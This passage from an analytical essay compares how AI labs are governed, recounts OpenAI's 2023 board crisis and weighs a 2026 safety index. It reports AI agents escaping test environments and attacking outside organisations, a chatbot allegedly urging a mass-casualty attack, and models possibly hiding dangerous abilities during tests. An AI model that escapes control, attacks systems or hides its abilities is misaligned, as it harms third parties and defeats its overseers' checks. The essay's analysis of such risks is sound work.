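| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | They also run a company that is trying to catch up |
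| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk has 82% of the votes that elect it |
| Meta | Meta's board | Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes that elect it |

Musk and Zuckerberg are the hardest to overrule, because each can replace directors who oppose him. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society and the environment, but gave up that legal commitment in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

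At Anthropic, the trust's four directors are a majority of the board and could in principle dismiss Amodei. The trustees own no shares, so they would lose no money by stopping a profitable product. If the shareholder majorities needed to change the trust are counted by ordinary votes, the founders can block any change with their 50.1%, but they cannot make one without other shareholders. The trust is therefore fairly safe from outside investors as long as the founders support it, but less secure if the founders and the large investors agree to weaken it.

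OpenAI's Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety across the company. But executives can overrule the group that advises them on safety, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a conflict of interest, because withholding a model for a year could reduce the value of its OpenAI shares, which pay for its charitable work.

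At Google DeepMind, Hassabis answers to Alphabet. This improves safety only if his superiors are more cautious than he is, and they could also tell him to hurry. The Institute could not find out who at Google can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Selling shares to the public gives outsiders more information than control. The rental deal between SpaceX and Anthropic, for example, became public through SpaceX's prospectus. New shareholders at either company can sell their shares or sue, but they can't outvote the founders. They can still influence the founders through the share price, which matters to staff paid in shares and managers who need to raise money. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, as Brockman has suggested it could, the Foundation will see within minutes how much a safety decision has cost it.

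### The five days when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's board has already tested its formal control of the company. On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman and said that he had not been consistently candid with them. They belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so neither Microsoft nor any other investor had the right to reverse their decision.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return as chief executive, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

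The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company together afterwards. OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving, a power Musk had pointed to in 2017, to protect Altman from the board that was supposed to supervise him. Many also had a financial reason, because they expected to sell some of their shares soon and the sale depended on the company's survival.

A board might do better in a different dispute. OpenAI's directors explained very little to the staff and were not trying to stop a particular model. If they had been able to show employees a frightening test result, more of them might have been willing to stay. Still, the directors Anthropic's trust elects would have the same difficulty if they dismissed a popular founder, especially since Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google could offer the staff jobs and computing power.

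Staff would have much less leverage if AI systems did most of a lab's research. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors could then dismiss a chief executive with less fear of a walkout. At SpaceX and Meta, the founders would be free of one of the few remaining limits on what they can do.

### Comparing the incidents of 2026

Reviewers for the latest index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. The index therefore doesn't cover the Hugging Face hack, the year's most serious known failure, which happened less than six weeks later, in July.

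| Lab | What happened, or what someone alleges | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents escaped from a test and attacked outside organisations | Hugging Face reported the attack |
| Anthropic | Models broke into outside systems during tests | Anthropic reported it |
| Anthropic | The US military may have used its AI in a strike on a school in Iran | Press reports |
| Google | A chatbot allegedly told a user to stage a mass-casualty attack | A wrongful-death lawsuit |
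| Meta | Failures to protect children, and sexual conversations by its chatbots | Court proceedings and outside criticism |

OpenAI's monitoring was slow to identify its own agents. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. OpenAI published that detailed report in late August, and METR and another outside group published their own findings at the same time, so outsiders now know far more about this failure than about most others.

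Anthropic's models also got out of their test environments, so the company had the same general kind of failure despite its better grades. The school strike raises a different worry, that a lab may not know how a powerful customer uses its system. Amodei said that he did not know how Claude had been used, and that the reported use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. That refusal is good evidence that the company will give up money over a principle, but Anthropic still did not fully know what its existing customers were doing.

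The cases against Google and Meta concern harm to ordinary users, so the table can't rank the four labs by severity. Meta's record on children includes a $375 million jury finding, while the claim against Google is still an allegation. Disclosure times are also hard to compare, because a lab that finds an old break-in by searching its logs looks slow if the time is measured from the break-in but fast if it is measured from the discovery.

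The number of reported incidents is an even worse measure, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. Suppose one lab has 10 serious incidents, notices 80% and reports all of those, so the public hears about 8. Another lab has 30, notices 20% and reports half of those, so the public hears about 3 and the lab looks safer than the first, even though it had three times as many incidents.

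OpenAI and Anthropic test their models extensively for dangerous abilities, and both have reported failures during those tests. Google and Meta have not reported similar failures, which could mean that their agents stayed under control, that they ran fewer risky tests, or that nobody noticed the failures. eWeek notes that Google DeepMind has described controls for its agents, including monitoring and ways to block them, but the description doesn't show how well they work. The index's reviewers also had trouble interpreting the lack of reported whistleblowing scandals at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, because there was almost no published information about how these companies treat whistleblowers.

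### The same questions for every model

Asking several models the same questions avoids some of these problems, because a lab can't improve its result by writing a better policy. The reviewers used results from four sets of tests, two of which Stanford University maintains. Anthropic and OpenAI did best. Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected, and DeepSeek and Mistral were well behind.

A published safety framework is not a reliable sign that a company's products cause less harm. In these results, Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms without a published framework, while Meta got a D- and xAI got an F despite having one. Known incidents also affected those grades, including reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children.

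One of Stanford's tests, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 harmful requests covering 314 kinds of risk. If a model refuses about 80% of them, the margin of error on its overall score is about one percentage point, so a five-point difference between two models is unlikely to be luck. But each kind of risk has only about 18 requests, so the margin for any one kind is about 18 points. That is far too wide to show, for example, which lab's model is better at refusing to help with a particular kind of weapon.

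Refusing harmful requests is also better evidence about misuse than about misalignment. A model could refuse every dangerous request from a user and still pursue a goal of its own while working as an agent for several days. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced systems might conceal dangerous abilities during tests, which could make a more capable model look safer than a weaker one. One of the index's reviewers was also unimpressed by good results, saying that passing such tests amounts to "basic functionality".

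Tests of more dangerous abilities are harder to compare, because each lab usually chooses its own outside testers and how much access they get. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their testers, who may be less independent as a result. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much the flagship model covered by the index would help people do serious harm.

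### Which differences hold up

The top of the ranking has been stable since the index began. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Fortune (2025) gives the order in the December 2025 edition, which used evidence from about seven months before the latest edition.

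| Lab | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C+ | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 2nd, C+ | 2nd, C |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, C | 3rd, C |
| xAI | 4th, D | 7th, F |
| Meta | 6th, D | 4th, D+ |

Some of this stability may come from the graders. The panel hardly changed between the last two editions, and reviewers who already thought Anthropic was the most careful lab may have read new evidence in that light. The grades also stayed fairly steady while all four leading American labs weakened their promises to pause, so a stable ranking can hide a general decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the weakened promises as the report's main finding.

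The best-supported difference is between the top three labs and xAI. xAI does worse in the panel's grades in every domain, in SaferAI's review of documents and in its record of harm, although its silence probably lowered its latest grade. The differences in legal control are also well supported, because they come from votes and charters that outsiders can check. Anthropic is also clearly more open, as the only one of the nine companies that publishes both a description of how its models should behave and the standing instructions they receive.

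The claim that Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI or Google to cause a catastrophe is based mostly on reputation. Anthropic has more detailed rules and its overseers have less money at stake, so it is reasonable to trust it somewhat more. But the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same letter grades in the two domains most relevant to catastrophic risk, and both companies' models broke out of tests.

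To apply the entry inequality, we need to estimate how much safer one lab is than another. Nobody can convert a safety grade such as a C+ into a probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell from the scorecards whether it would make a large difference if Anthropic led instead of OpenAI or Google. The scorecards give a stronger reason to worry if xAI takes the lead, since it has the weakest safety record of the American labs and an owner whom nobody can outvote.
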